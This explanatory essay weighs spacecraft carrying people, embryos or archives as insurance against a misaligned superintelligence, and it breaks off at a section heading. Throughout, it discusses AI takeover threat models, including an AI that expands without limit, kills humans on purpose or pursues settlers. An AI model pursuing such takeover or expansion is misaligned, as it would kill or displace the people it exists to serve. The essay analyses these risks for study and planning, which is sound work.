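# Launching human seed probes to escape a misaligned superintelligence

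## What the proposal is and where it came from

A human seed probe is a spacecraft that would carry people, or the means to restart a human population, somewhere beyond Earth. People have long discussed the idea as a safeguard against asteroids and nuclear war. A few people have also proposed it as insurance against artificial intelligence. The probe would leave before an AI that does not care about human survival takes control of the planet, and it would stay far enough away so that the AI never reaches it.

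A seed is anything launched from Earth so that humanity, or a record of it, can continue elsewhere. It might be a crew of living adults, frozen embryos with machines to gestate and raise them, an archive, or a radio message. A crew can start again unaided if its equipment keeps working, but an archive or message does nothing until it is found by someone able to read it and willing to help.

A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, from engineering to persuasion. It is misaligned if its goals conflict with human survival or ignore it. Takeover is the point after which humans can no longer stop or correct the AI. An AI that ran enough of the world's power stations, factories and laboratories might pass that point without a war or any other visible event, which would make it hard to time a launch just before takeover.

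The usual explanation for why such an AI would chase one small ship is that it would have instrumental goals, things an agent wants because they help with almost any final goal. An AI whose only aim is to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible could prove more with more computers. Computers need energy and raw material, so the AI has a reason to take over the power supply, then the planet's surface, then other planets. People on the planet could stop it by switching it off. People who have left could, given a few centuries, build a second superintelligence with other aims and compete for the same stars. So the AI could have a reason to chase a seed without any malice. Even if it never gave chase, its probes might reach the seed because they were going everywhere, and they would still count as pursuers.

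This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has observed a superintelligence expanding. An AI that could fully meet its goal with modest resources would have much less reason to leave the solar system, so a seed might be safe without travelling far. Planners could not count on this, because they would not get to choose which AI they were escaping.

### From a map of last resorts to an archive on Mars

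By the mid-2010s, a one-page map contained most of the proposal's elements. Alexey Turchin (2014) mapped responses to every kind of extinction risk in *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, and kept revising the map until 2017. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, Plan C is to preserve information about humanity, and Plan D is a collection of improbable ideas.

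Turchin puts space travel in Plan B and lists the options in order of ambition. The first are space stations as temporary shelters and a Moon or Mars base of 100 to 1,000 people. Next come a self-sustaining Martian colony of a million and "millions of colonies" inside the icy bodies of the Oort cloud, far outside the orbits of the planets. For travel to the stars, he lists nuclear-powered "generation ships", whose first passengers would die on the way and whose descendants would arrive, and starships with immortal people aboard. He also lists self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Plan C includes seeds with nobody alive on board, in the form of hoards on the Moon, frozen brains and interstellar messages with DNA. These are intended for other civilisations, one of which might bring humans back.

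In a note on the map, Turchin ranks Plans B, C and D below Plan A and gives them only a small chance of survival. Turchin lists AI and self-copying nanomachines among the new dangers that a humanity scattered between the stars would face, so on this map distance does not remove the threat from AI. Under the heading of choosing how to go extinct, Turchin prefers an unfriendly AI to a pandemic, because the AI might keep a memory of humanity and some human values. That removes part of the case for launching an archive, since an AI that had learned from most of what people have written would already be a sort of archive, though people could not rely on the AI to preserve it.

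The map covers all extinction risks at once. A forum commenter writing as 142857 made the link to AI directly. If unaligned AI is a long way off, the commenter advised investing in space travel and leaving the solar system before it arrives. If it is close, the commenter proposed a "budget solution" of sending human brains into space and hoping that some powerful and benevolent species finds and revives them. The commenter gave no figures but correctly made the choice of cargo depend on the time available, a point missing from grander schemes. The plan for short timelines, however, depends on aliens that nobody has ever detected.

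The best-known objection predates the map and comes from a 2012 conversation between Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX was working towards a settlement on Mars. Two second-hand accounts of the conversation differ on what Hassabis's objection was.

Fox News, citing Business Insider, reported that Musk hinted people could avoid the threats to Earth by colonising Mars. Hassabis replied that the plan would not work if AI was involved, because AI that accompanied the settlers would destroy the colony. Peter Thiel, an investor and friend of Musk's, told the story differently in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. UnHerd (2025) reports that, in Thiel's account, Musk and Hassabis were discussing whether AI or interplanetary travel mattered more, and Musk "went quiet" after Hassabis told him, "my AI will be able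 to follow you to Mars."

In the first account the settlers bring the AI with them, while in Thiel's it follows them, and the two threats call for entirely different remedies. Settlers could in principle leave a dangerous AI behind, but in practice they would want a lot of advanced machinery with them. Fox News itself mentions a study in which an AI-driven robot chemist made catalysts for producing oxygen from Martian ores without human intervention, work that might have taken human chemists lifetimes. A ship full of embryos would depend on such machines even more, since there would be no adults to take over when they failed. Against an AI that pursued the settlers, only speed, distance or concealment would help.

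In Thiel's version, Mars is a poor refuge. An AI is software, so it could travel there by radio if a computer at the other end accepted it. Mars is between roughly 55 million and 400 million km from Earth, a distance that radio signals cover in about 3 to 22 minutes. A colony that cut every link with Earth would last longer, but only until a ship arrived, which would take months with present rockets.

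Thiel concluded from the exchange that Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point and then stopped believing in Mars. His conclusion needs some discounting. Thiel says Musk expected "the socialist US government, the woke AI" to follow the settlers, which is a fear of political control rather than extinction. The loss of faith is also Thiel's inference. In the longer passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution*, Musk says that there is nowhere to go, and about two hours after dinner, at home, Thiel works out what this must mean. Musk has continued to argue for Mars in public. UnHerd notes that in May 2025 he told an interviewer that colonising Mars was essential to the long-term survival of civilisation. In July 2026 he said that Mars could shield humanity from rogue AI.

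The most recent version of the idea involves no people. On 1 December 2026 the American magazine Tablet released the first episode of "God Coded", a series of interviews about faith and technology, with Musk as the guest. According to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the programme, Musk suggested storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He feared a new dark age. He said the Romans could build aqueducts, but after their western empire fell, western Europe spent hundreds of years in the mud. InternetUA objects that this is too simple, since crafts and engineering kept developing in parts of Europe and elsewhere.

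*Маск назвал три угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026), a report from the Russian military's television channel Звезда, summarizes Musk as naming loss of control over AI as one of three dangers, along with world war and natural disaster. Musk said only that the probability was "not zero". The report traces the archive to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scholars on a remote planet compile an encyclopedia as a galactic empire decays.

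The plan has few details so far. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) describes using a laser to engrave tiny text on stone or an equally tough material. The text would need no electricity and could last for millennia. InternetUA reports that Musk has not explained what the storage medium would be or how later generations would access it. Perfil adds that the plan has no launch date or budget.

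The archive has an obvious flaw as a defence against forgetting, because people who have forgotten how to build aqueducts cannot fetch a library from the Moon. The best answer is that colonists could read the copy on Mars, if a colony were there and outlived the collapse on Earth. According to InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said that civilisation would rise again if a core of it remained. But a takeover puts that condition in doubt. A war leaves survivors whose descendants may one day need the library, while a misaligned superintelligence may leave no survivors, or none that it allows to build rockets. The chosen sites are also a problem. InternetUA points out that Musk also plans to build a satellite network for AI, called Starmind, and to turn the Moon into a large industrial site, so the nearer copies would sit among the machines that a hostile AI would be most likely to control.

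Musk advocates leaving Earth, but he has also put a good deal of effort into steering AI from Earth, which is Plan A in Turchin's scheme, so it would be unfair to read the archive as his answer to AI. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript of the interview, Musk expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and hopes for something like the friendly guardian AIs of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. He argues that humans should stay on as a last safety backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. He also recalls founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because he worried that the people in charge there did not care whether humanity survived. Fox News reports that after the 2012 conversation Musk put money into Hassabis's company to learn about the technology, and later started an AI company, xAI.

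### What a plan has to get right

Hassabis's remark is a fatal objection to some seed probe plans and no problem for others, depending on whether five conditions all hold at once.

1. The disaster is one that distance helps with. Spreading out protects against an asteroid, which hits one planet. It protects much less against a correlated risk, a danger that will probably strike the other settlements too if it strikes one.
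2. The seed leaves in time. It has to go before the takeover, and with enough of a head start, the time between its own launch and the launch of the first AI probe that could catch it.
3. No pursuer catches it or finds it. The seed must outrun the AI's probes, hide from them, or stay ahead of the expansion front, the outer edge of the region they have reached. (A signal might do better and pass a cosmic horizon beyond which nothing sent later can follow.)
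4. It can rebuild. Something at the far end has to turn the cargo back into a living population, or at least into a record that somebody reads.
5. The attempt does not make matters worse, whether by provoking the AI, by hastening its expansion, or by drawing money and talent away from preventing the takeover.

A seed that does well on one of these criteria often does badly on another. A large Martian colony perhaps has the best prospects of rebuilding, but it has almost no chance of staying out of reach. A radio message travels at the speed of light, so no probe can overtake it, but it can lead to rebuilding only if someone receives it.

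The chance that the first four conditions all hold is the product of their probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier conditions have held. If a planner gives each one an even chance, the product is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Improving the easy conditions does little if a hard one remains very unlikely. With three conditions at 90% and the other at 1%, the product is about 0.7%, and spending more on those three can't raise it above 1%.

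The fifth condition differs from the others because failing to meet it endangers everyone who stays behind. Suppose the chance of a takeover that kills everyone on Earth is 10%, and the seed has a 6.25% chance of surviving one. Without a launch, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving in some form. If the launch programme raises the chance of that takeover to 11%, Earth's chance of survival falls to 89%, and the seed adds 6.25% of the remaining 11%, or about 0.7%. The total is 89.7%, slightly worse than doing nothing, even when the survival of a handful of colonists is counted as equal to the survival of everyone on Earth. These figures are invented, but any real plan would have to come out ahead in the same comparison.

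## Which AI disasters a seed could survive

A second planet protects humanity only against disasters that stay on the first. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a disaster caused by AI would spread. In a passage quoted by Rendall (2024) in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, he writes that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to strike other planets once they have struck one, but that unaligned AI is "almost completely correlated" across planets. Ord puts it in the same class as vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. He concludes that settling space would not be enough to remove the risk.

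A Mars colony protects humanity less if the disasters that would kill everyone on Earth are likely to kill the colony too. Let p be the chance that a disaster kills everyone on Earth, and q the chance that the colony also dies if that happens. The chance of losing both is p × q. If p is 10% and the colony faces an independent 10% risk, the chance of human extinction is 1%. If q is 95%, the chance is 9.5%, only half a percentage point lower than without the colony. A third or fourth settlement then adds little, because a disaster that reaches the second can usually reach the others.

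According to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 17%, including about 10 percentage points from unaligned AI. So a settlement programme that removed every other danger would still leave a risk of about 10%. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, and "existential catastrophe" includes disasters that leave people alive but permanently ruin their prospects.

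*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) takes the opposite view of spreading out, arguing that threats to a spacefaring species shrink as the species grows. Settling a nearby star removes the risk of extinction through interplanetary war or trouble with the home star, and a species spread over much of the galaxy need not fear supernovae either. A superintelligence, unlike a supernova, could build ships and follow the settlers. The paper maintains that its reasoning holds even if someone turns the machinery of expansion against life, which is plausible for a species that already occupies thousands of stars but much less so for one with a single ship in flight.

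### How the AI would get there

Rendall accepts Ord's argument about vacuum collapse but questions whether it applies to AI. His post criticizes the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that settling space would lower the risk of extinction by much. Rendall points out that a misaligned AI travelling between worlds as information needs a recipient. Some settlers would have left Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and would not want to hear from it. Some might use their own superintelligence to block transmissions, and others might give up modern technology altogether. Rendall admits that even totalitarian states failed to stop people listening to foreign radio, and that a superintelligence might be very good at persuading settlers to listen. But with enough settlements, only a minority would have to resist for humanity to survive.

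This reply depends heavily on the number of settlements. If each has a 10% chance of keeping the AI out, and the chances are independent, then ten settlements give a 65% chance that at least one survives, compared with 10% for a single settlement. But Ord denies that the chances are independent, because a trick that fools one settlement might well fool all ten.

A commenter under the post, titotal, objected that an AI that wanted to kill the settlers would not need a receiver, since it could send a killer probe, which is far easier to send than a colony. A present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Rendall answered that such an attack would require strange motives, and that settlers who could see a probe coming might have the advantage over a distant attacker. Titotal then asked why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian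 Ocean. If it would kill them because it wants all available matter for computing, it would have the same reason to kill a colony on Pluto.

Titotal has the stronger argument about the solar system. Rendall concedes that settlers who have given up modern technology would not even see a probe coming. But titotal also thinks it very unlikely that every misaligned AI would want to hunt down tiny remnants of humanity. This matters for a seed because it means that "unaligned AI" covers several disasters, some of which reach farther than others.

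### Garrett's case for spreading out, and his own caveat

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett is more hopeful than Ord. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that AI becomes less of a threat once people and the AI no longer share the same limited space. If AI destroys one planet, people on the others may survive and learn from the failure. People could also study advanced AI at isolated outposts without endangering everybody.

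The outposts are the weak part of the plan. An AI able to overwhelm a planet could probably also leave it, so the outposts would be isolated only as long as the AI was confined. Another commenter under Rendall's post, JordanStone, argued that more colonies mean more chances for one to build something that destroys the rest. If each of 100 colonies has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

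Garrett also suggests that AI typically ends technical civilisations before they settle other planets, which would explain why astronomers have found no others. Using optimistic values for how often life and intelligence arise, he estimates that the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy is about 0.01 times their average lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two, so we should expect silence. But he notes that biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude smaller, and on those values we should expect silence even if AI never ended a civilisation. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with his view that machine civilisations would be well suited to exploring the galaxy. If AIs usually kill their makers, and we see no sign of the AIs, then they usually fail to spread. That would improve a seed's chances of survival, though the evidence for it is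 very thin.

Garrett's caveat about timing weakens his proposal more than either objection does. He writes that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades and possibly centuries. Software improves as computing power and data grow, but energy and materials limit spaceflight. He expects AI to be a key tool in solving the engineering problems, so a colony built quickly would probably have needed systems much like the one it was meant to escape.

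### Sorting the disasters

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger list several dozen ways AI could end civilisation, sorted by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the harm. Narrow AI is good at one kind of task and depends on people. Young AI is slightly above human level, can improve itself, and still has to fight for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the Earth, and perhaps more. The harm may come from human error or malice, from companies gambling for profit, from the AI's own goals, or from a clash between several parties. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities to future work.

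Someone planning a refuge needs to know how far the killing extends and whether it ever stops. Some classifications blur this. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), for example, covers events that kill all or almost all humans, and the difference between the two matters for a refuge. The table groups the scenarios by reach and counts a base on the Moon or Mars only if it can make its own air, food and spare parts.

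| Disaster | Shelter on Earth | Base on the Moon or Mars | Interstellar seed | Cheapest sufficient option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expands without limit | No | No | Only if the AI never reaches it | Interstellar seed |
| AI kills people, then halts | Yes, if Earth stays habitable | Yes, if the AI halts before reaching it | Yes | Hidden shelter on Earth |
| AI stays on Earth | Only if the AI leaves room for people | Yes, if the AI leaves it alone | Yes | Base on the Moon |
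| War between AIs | Yes, during the fighting | Perhaps, but it may be a target | Yes, if the winner never reaches it | Shelter on Earth, unless an expanding AI wins |
| AI-made pandemic, no takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remote island or filtered shelter |

### An AI that expands without limit

People in bunkers might survive the takeover but die from the industrial growth that follows. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* explains that a superintelligence in control of the world could double its industry much faster than humans ever have. It might capture all the Sun's energy, take the planets apart for raw materials, or cover the Earth's surface with machinery and scorch it with waste heat.

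Waste heat from a fast-growing industry would be enough on its own to make the Earth uninhabitable for people. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow six-thousandfold in under 13 years, and industry would then release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, this would require a temperature about 19% higher, raising the average at the surface from 15°C to roughly 70°C. People could not wait this out in a stocked bunker, because the heat would not end.

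A seed on Mars would last longer, but only until the AI needed the planet's sunlight or rock. Turchin and Denkenberger think that large-scale engineering in the solar system might require dismantling the Earth, because geology has concentrated many elements there that are scarce elsewhere. A base on the Moon would be very close to that work. Only a seed that had left the solar system would have a chance of surviving.

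In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an AI that cared about people even slightly would probably keep them alive, because this would use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach and probably delay its expansion by less than a month. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

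Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and the figures are guesses, but his breakdown is useful. About 15 of the 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, and a base on Mars would offer very little protection against that. Most of the rest come from AIs that kill everyone on purpose, either to secure the takeover or because they want people dead, and such an AI would have reason to attack a base too. If the AI cares slightly about people, they survive on Earth, and humanity doesn't need the seed to avoid extinction. So a seed meant to insure against takeover has to be designed to survive an AI that cares nothing for people and keeps expanding.

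### An AI that stops, or stays at home

An AI might also wipe out most of humanity and then fail. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several ways it could fail. A hardware fault could corrupt its goals, or it could introduce a fatal bug while rewriting its own code. It could learn to trigger its own reward signal and stop pursuing anything else. It might also conclude that its goals are arbitrary and stop acting. They think an AI is unlikely to halt at a late stage. They also warn that robots and military drones might keep operating without central control, so survivors could not assume the planet was safe once the AI had failed.

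An AI that failed early would probably leave people alive, because killing everyone is difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how his team studied whether an AI could do it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They found that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. To kill everyone, an AI would have to keep operating after society had collapsed and no people were left to maintain it. If it stopped before then, people could survive in a hidden shelter with a few years' food and would not need a starship.

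Climate change could outlast the AI that caused it. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, which last for hundreds or thousands of years, could leave no habitable place on Earth. Even if the AI broke down a week after releasing them, survivors would need a sealed, cooled habitat that could run for centuries. A Mars colony needs roughly the same equipment, so a colony that already had it would be in a better position than people with only a bunker and stored food.

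The case for a base on the Moon or Mars is strongest if the AI uses the Earth's surface and has no interest in anything beyond it. Anders Sandberg, who has long written about extinction risks, says in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* that a Moon habitat would have nearly the same advantages as Mars, which "just happens to be rich in some convenient resources". The Moon would therefore be the cheaper choice if people can learn to live off its resources. Either base would be safe only as long as the AI didn't see it as a potential rival.

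Turchin and Denkenberger consider the reverse case, in which the AI moves its activities into space and ignores humanity. It would probably leave behind some system to prevent people from building another AI or space weapons. Life on Earth might go on much as before, unless the AI's engineering works shaded the planet or exhaust from its starships irradiated it. A seed would put its passengers in more danger, because it would take them from the one place where the AI tolerated them into the region it was occupying.

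### Wars and plagues

Two or more AIs might reach dangerous strength at nearly the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build human-level AI, all within two years of one another. If their successes are evenly spaced, the gap between them is about seven days (730 divided by 100), which may be too short for the leader to secure control. The estimate depends heavily on the even spacing, since one team with a six-month lead would make the average irrelevant. Turchin and Denkenberger think a shooting war between AIs would endanger people mainly through indirect effects, like the nuclear winter after a war between superpowers. People would face another danger if one of the AIs cared about them, because an enemy could blackmail that AI by threatening to release a virus.

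A shelter on Earth would help its occupants survive the fighting, but they would then have to deal with the winner. A contributor to the forum thread *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?* says that an AI that caused a nuclear war would probably still be there afterwards and would probably kill the survivors. That is too pessimistic if the AIs destroyed each other or if one that valued people won. If an expanding AI won, only a seed already on its way would have a chance. During such a war, a large base on the Moon would be worth capturing for its factories and launch equipment.

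A pandemic could happen without an AI takeover, and it may be the nearest of these dangers. Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models can already guide a motivated user in developing biological weapons. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, as Vermeer points out in *Scientific American*, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. His team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off.

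Some communities are already nearly cut off. Vaniver's *Biodefense Shelters* gives the example of the Pitcairn Islands in the South Pacific, where the mutineers of HMS Bounty and their companions lived for 18 years without outside contact. The islands support farming, and a ship visits about once a year. If the world took six months to notice a silent pandemic, the islanders would have about an even chance of hearing the warning before the next ship arrived. With ten such islands on unrelated shipping schedules, the chance that at least one escaped would be 99.9%.

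An island would not be enough protection against mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. *The Four Pillars* describes a worst case in which one such organism infects people, animals and plants, persists in soil and dust, and spreads worldwide within months. Outdoor farming would then be impossible. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* proposes a plastic tent inside a larger building. Air passed through several filters in a row would keep the pressure in the tent slightly raised.

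Four people in a shelter would need up to 100,000 cubic metres of air for a year, including a generous margin. At ten million microbes per cubic metre, a level recorded in severe dust storms, that air would contain a trillion microbes. To keep the chance of any getting in at 1%, the filters must let through no more than one in 100 trillion. Filters tested in series at the Los Alamos laboratory let through about one in a trillion on average, so the design must perform a hundred times better than that. Materials for a six-person shelter cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per person, excluding labour. A thousand shelters would hold 6,000 people, about the number Vermeer thinks could restart the species, and the materials would cost $46 million. The designer does not claim to know how the occupants would live after their supplies ran out. A Mars colony would have the same problem, and its supplies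 would have to come from farther away.

### Shelters on Earth against colonies in space

Sandberg defends Musk's wish to settle Mars, though he accepts that refuges on Earth would cost little by comparison. In his Oxford Uehiro Centre post, he argues that Mars has natural advantages as a refuge. The long voyage works as a quarantine, the communication delay limits the spread of dangerous information, and weapons would have to cross interplanetary space. He concedes that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but he thinks dispersion would give people more time to respond. He adds that a refuge can protect against dangers nobody has thought of, a benefit that comparisons by scenario tend to miss.

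Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers nuclear submarines, remote islands and bunkers the best ways to survive a catastrophe. Submarine refuges could cost from $1 million to $100 billion and take 5 to 30 years to prepare, depending on how ambitious they are. He gives plans to survive a catastrophe about a 1% chance of working, compared with 10% for plans to prevent one. These are rough personal estimates, though he has catalogued many such plans.

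The time needed to build a space colony is a stronger objection than the cost, and a familiar one on forums where people discuss these risks. By the time a colony could restart civilisation without help from Earth, most of the danger from anything other than AI would have struck or passed. The same effort would improve shelters on Earth much sooner. Even a finished colony would be no use against an AI that took over the solar system.

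Arepo, a commenter under Rendall's post, replied that bunkers on a single planet do not look reliable over more than a century or so, and that a colony could be worth having without being fully independent, since it would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic and then send people back to Earth. This is a fair argument for Mars as a backup against disasters other than a misaligned superintelligence. Even that kind of colony is a long way off. One reader of Sandberg's post suggested Antarctica as a test, since it has air, water and regular flights, and nobody has yet built a settlement there that can pay its own way, let alone feed itself.

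## What to send and how heavy it is

A seed meant to survive an expanding AI has to leave the solar system, and every extra kilogram makes it slower or more expensive to launch. The possible cargoes range from a radio message, which weighs nothing, to a ship for 100,000 people, which might weigh ten million tonnes. The ship would weigh about a hundred billion times as much as an archive engraved on thin metal discs.

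### Why mass decides speed

The energy needed to bring one kilogram to speed v is (γ − 1)c², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds this is almost exactly ½v². As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so no finite amount of energy can bring a cargo to that speed.

At 0.1c, γ is about 1.005, and one tonne needs 4.5 × 10^17 joules, which the world uses in six to seven hours. At 0.99c, γ is about 7.1, and one tonne needs 5.5 × 10^20 joules, or more than ten months of world energy use. At the lower end of the range, a tenth of the speed takes a hundredth of the energy, so the energy that sends one tonne at 0.1c could send 100 tonnes at 0.01c. The one-tonne cargo would reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star at 4.2 light years, in about 42 years, and the 100-tonne cargo would take about 420.

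A rocket needs more than this minimum because it also has to accelerate the propellant it has not yet used. By the rocket equation, the ratio of a ship's mass at departure to its mass with empty tanks is e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km per second. To reach 0.01c, such a rocket would need a mass at departure of about 10^289 tonnes for each tonne delivered, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

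Nuclear fusion might give an exhaust speed of 0.03c, although nobody has built such an engine. A fusion rocket heading for 0.1c would need a total launch mass of 28 tonnes for every tonne of ship and cargo. If it also had to stop at the far end, its total change in speed would double, which would square the mass ratio to nearly 800. The exhaust would then carry about 70 times as much energy as the ship and cargo have at cruising speed, or 18 days of world energy use per tonne delivered. At 0.01c, the same engine could accelerate and stop with less than one tonne of propellant per tonne delivered.

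A laser in the solar system could push a ship by shining on a reflective sail, so the ship wouldn't have to carry propellant. Light pushes weakly, so reaching 0.1c takes a beam with about ten times the ship's final kinetic energy. The beam would use nearly three days of world energy use per tonne, even if the laser is perfectly efficient and no light misses the sail. The laser would also have to keep running until the ship reached full speed, and an AI that took over before then could switch it off.

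The destination would have no laser to slow the ship down. The ship could brake with an electric sail, a set of long charged wires that push against the thin gas flowing out from a star. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a crewed design that brakes this way. At 0.1c, a seed that didn't brake would cross a planetary system as wide as Neptune's orbit in three and a half days, which would be useless to a crew. An archive could be sent without brakes, but anyone who wanted to read it would have to notice it and catch it.

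### A living crew

Hein and colleagues use "world ship" for a self-sufficient generation ship carrying more than 100,000 people. One design they compare would house 100,000 people in a stack of rotating rings. It would weigh 10 million tonnes empty, or 100 tonnes per person, and carry 50 million tonnes of propellant to cruise at 0.01c. Getting even the empty ship to that speed would take about as much energy as the world now uses in 70 years, and getting it to 0.1c would take more than 7,000 years' worth.

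The mass per person depends mostly on how the passengers are meant to live. Designs from the 1980s that recreate open countryside or a small sea weigh between 800,000 and nearly 9 million tonnes per person. The most crowded design, the Enzmann starship, would leave with 20,000 people and arrive with 200,000. The table in *World ships* lists its mass as 15 tonnes per person at departure and 1.5 on arrival, but the paper's text gives figures ten times as high. Smaller apartments would reduce the ring design's mass only slightly, because more than 90% of it is radiation shielding.

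A smaller crew would help more, but researchers disagree about how small it can be. Hein and colleagues cite one estimate of several tens of thousands of people, which allows for genetic drift and disasters on board, and others far lower. Chrysalis, which won a design contest run by the interstellar research group Project Hyperion, would carry about 1,000 people in a cylinder 58 km long. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) reports that the ship would use fusion engines to reach 0.01c and take about 400 years to get to Proxima Centauri. The article also warns that the 400-year figure is arbitrary, because no one knows how to propel something that size.

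Keeping the passengers alive may be as hard as moving them. Soviet researchers at Krasnoyarsk ran a sealed life support system with people inside for up to 180 days, and a Chinese crew spent a year in a similar system called Yuegong-1, though Centauri Dreams could not confirm that it was completely closed. Biosphere 2, a large American experiment, had serious problems with carbon dioxide and food. The best result so far therefore lasted about one four-hundredth as long as the Chrysalis voyage would. The ship's machinery would wear out too. Hein and colleagues expect that a world ship would need several components repaired or replaced every second, and they doubt that anyone could afford to build one before 2300.

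Chrysalis also proposes that three or four generations of future passengers live in sealed habitats in Antarctica before launch, to select people suited to the voyage and teach them to cooperate. At 25 years per generation, this would take 75 to 100 years. A planner who expects superintelligence within decades would have to skip this step and put an untested society on board.

Hibernation would allow a much smaller ship. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Starship “Egg”*, astrobiologist David Warmflash describes a crew of about a hundred adults, mostly young women, who would sleep through the voyage alongside many thousands of frozen embryos. After landing, they would carry pregnancies and raise the children. Centauri Dreams reports an estimate by Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter that carrying one person between the stars takes about 100 tonnes. At that rate, a hundred adults would need 10,000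 tonnes, a thousandth of the ring ship's mass. But nobody can yet put a person into hibernation for a year, let alone for centuries.

### Frozen embryos

A human embryo a few days old is roughly 0.15 mm across and weighs about two millionths of a gram. Ten thousand of them weigh about a fiftieth of a gram, so nearly all the mass of an embryo ship is equipment.

In *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012) argue that embryos remove the need for speed. Designers of scientific missions usually want results within a researcher's career, so they need very fast ships, which create problems of propulsion, mass, collisions and braking. A mission to found a colony that keeps humanity alive can take as long as the embryos last. They think a solar sail that could be built in the near term might be enough to launch such a mission, provided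 that artificial wombs have matured. They consider frozen adults a worse cargo for slow ships, because cosmic ray damage could limit how long the adults can travel.

A slow seed is easier to propel, but it would lack the speed needed to outrun a pursuer. At 0.001c, or 300 km per second, the trip to Proxima Centauri takes about 4,200 years.

The equipment is also much further from ready than the freezer. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, notes that no artificial womb can yet take an embryo to birth. Something would also have to raise the children, and Hein and Baxter estimated that a computer matching the human brain would weigh about 40 tonnes around mid-century, plus 100 tonnes of radiators and 100 tonnes of solar cells. They assumed that it needs as many operations per second as a simulated brain, which could be far more than necessary. A reader of Centauri Dreams thought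 their estimate much too conservative, since chips modelled on the brain already use very little power. Hein and Baxter say that the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090 if trends continue. Wombs, living quarters and landing gear would not shrink in the same way.

### How long embryos keep

The longest proven storage of a human embryo is just over 30 years. CBS News' *Baby born from decades-old frozen embryo* (2025) describes a boy born in Ohio in July 2025 from an embryo stored for 11,148 days. His parents had received three embryos from the same donor, of which one died during thawing and only one of the other two implanted. ABC News' *After tragedy, a couple welcomes a daughter born from an embryo* (2026) reports a birth in Athens in September 2026 after 22 years of storage. Individual births prove that long storage can work, but they don't show how often it fails.

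There is much more evidence on failure rates, though it covers shorter periods. *Effect of cryopreservation duration on pregnancy outcomes in embryos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 studies covering 254,017 embryo transfers or patients. The odds of an embryo surviving the thaw were 16% lower after more than five years. Compared with embryos stored for three months or less, the odds of a live birth were 26% lower after six months but only 20% lower after two years. If 40% of transfers lead to a live birth after short storage, 20% lower odds mean that about 35% do after two years.

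The results stop getting worse after the early drop, whereas they should keep declining if cold storage were slowly killing embryos. Part of that drop may come from clinics using their best embryos first, and Wei and colleagues could not adjust properly for embryo quality or the mother's age. Breeders have also re-established a disbanded rabbit population from embryos frozen for 15 years (*Successful re-establishment of a rabbit population*). A colony would need that kind of success, but the rabbit embryos developed in living mothers, and 15 years is a small part of an interstellar voyage.

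### What radiation does to them

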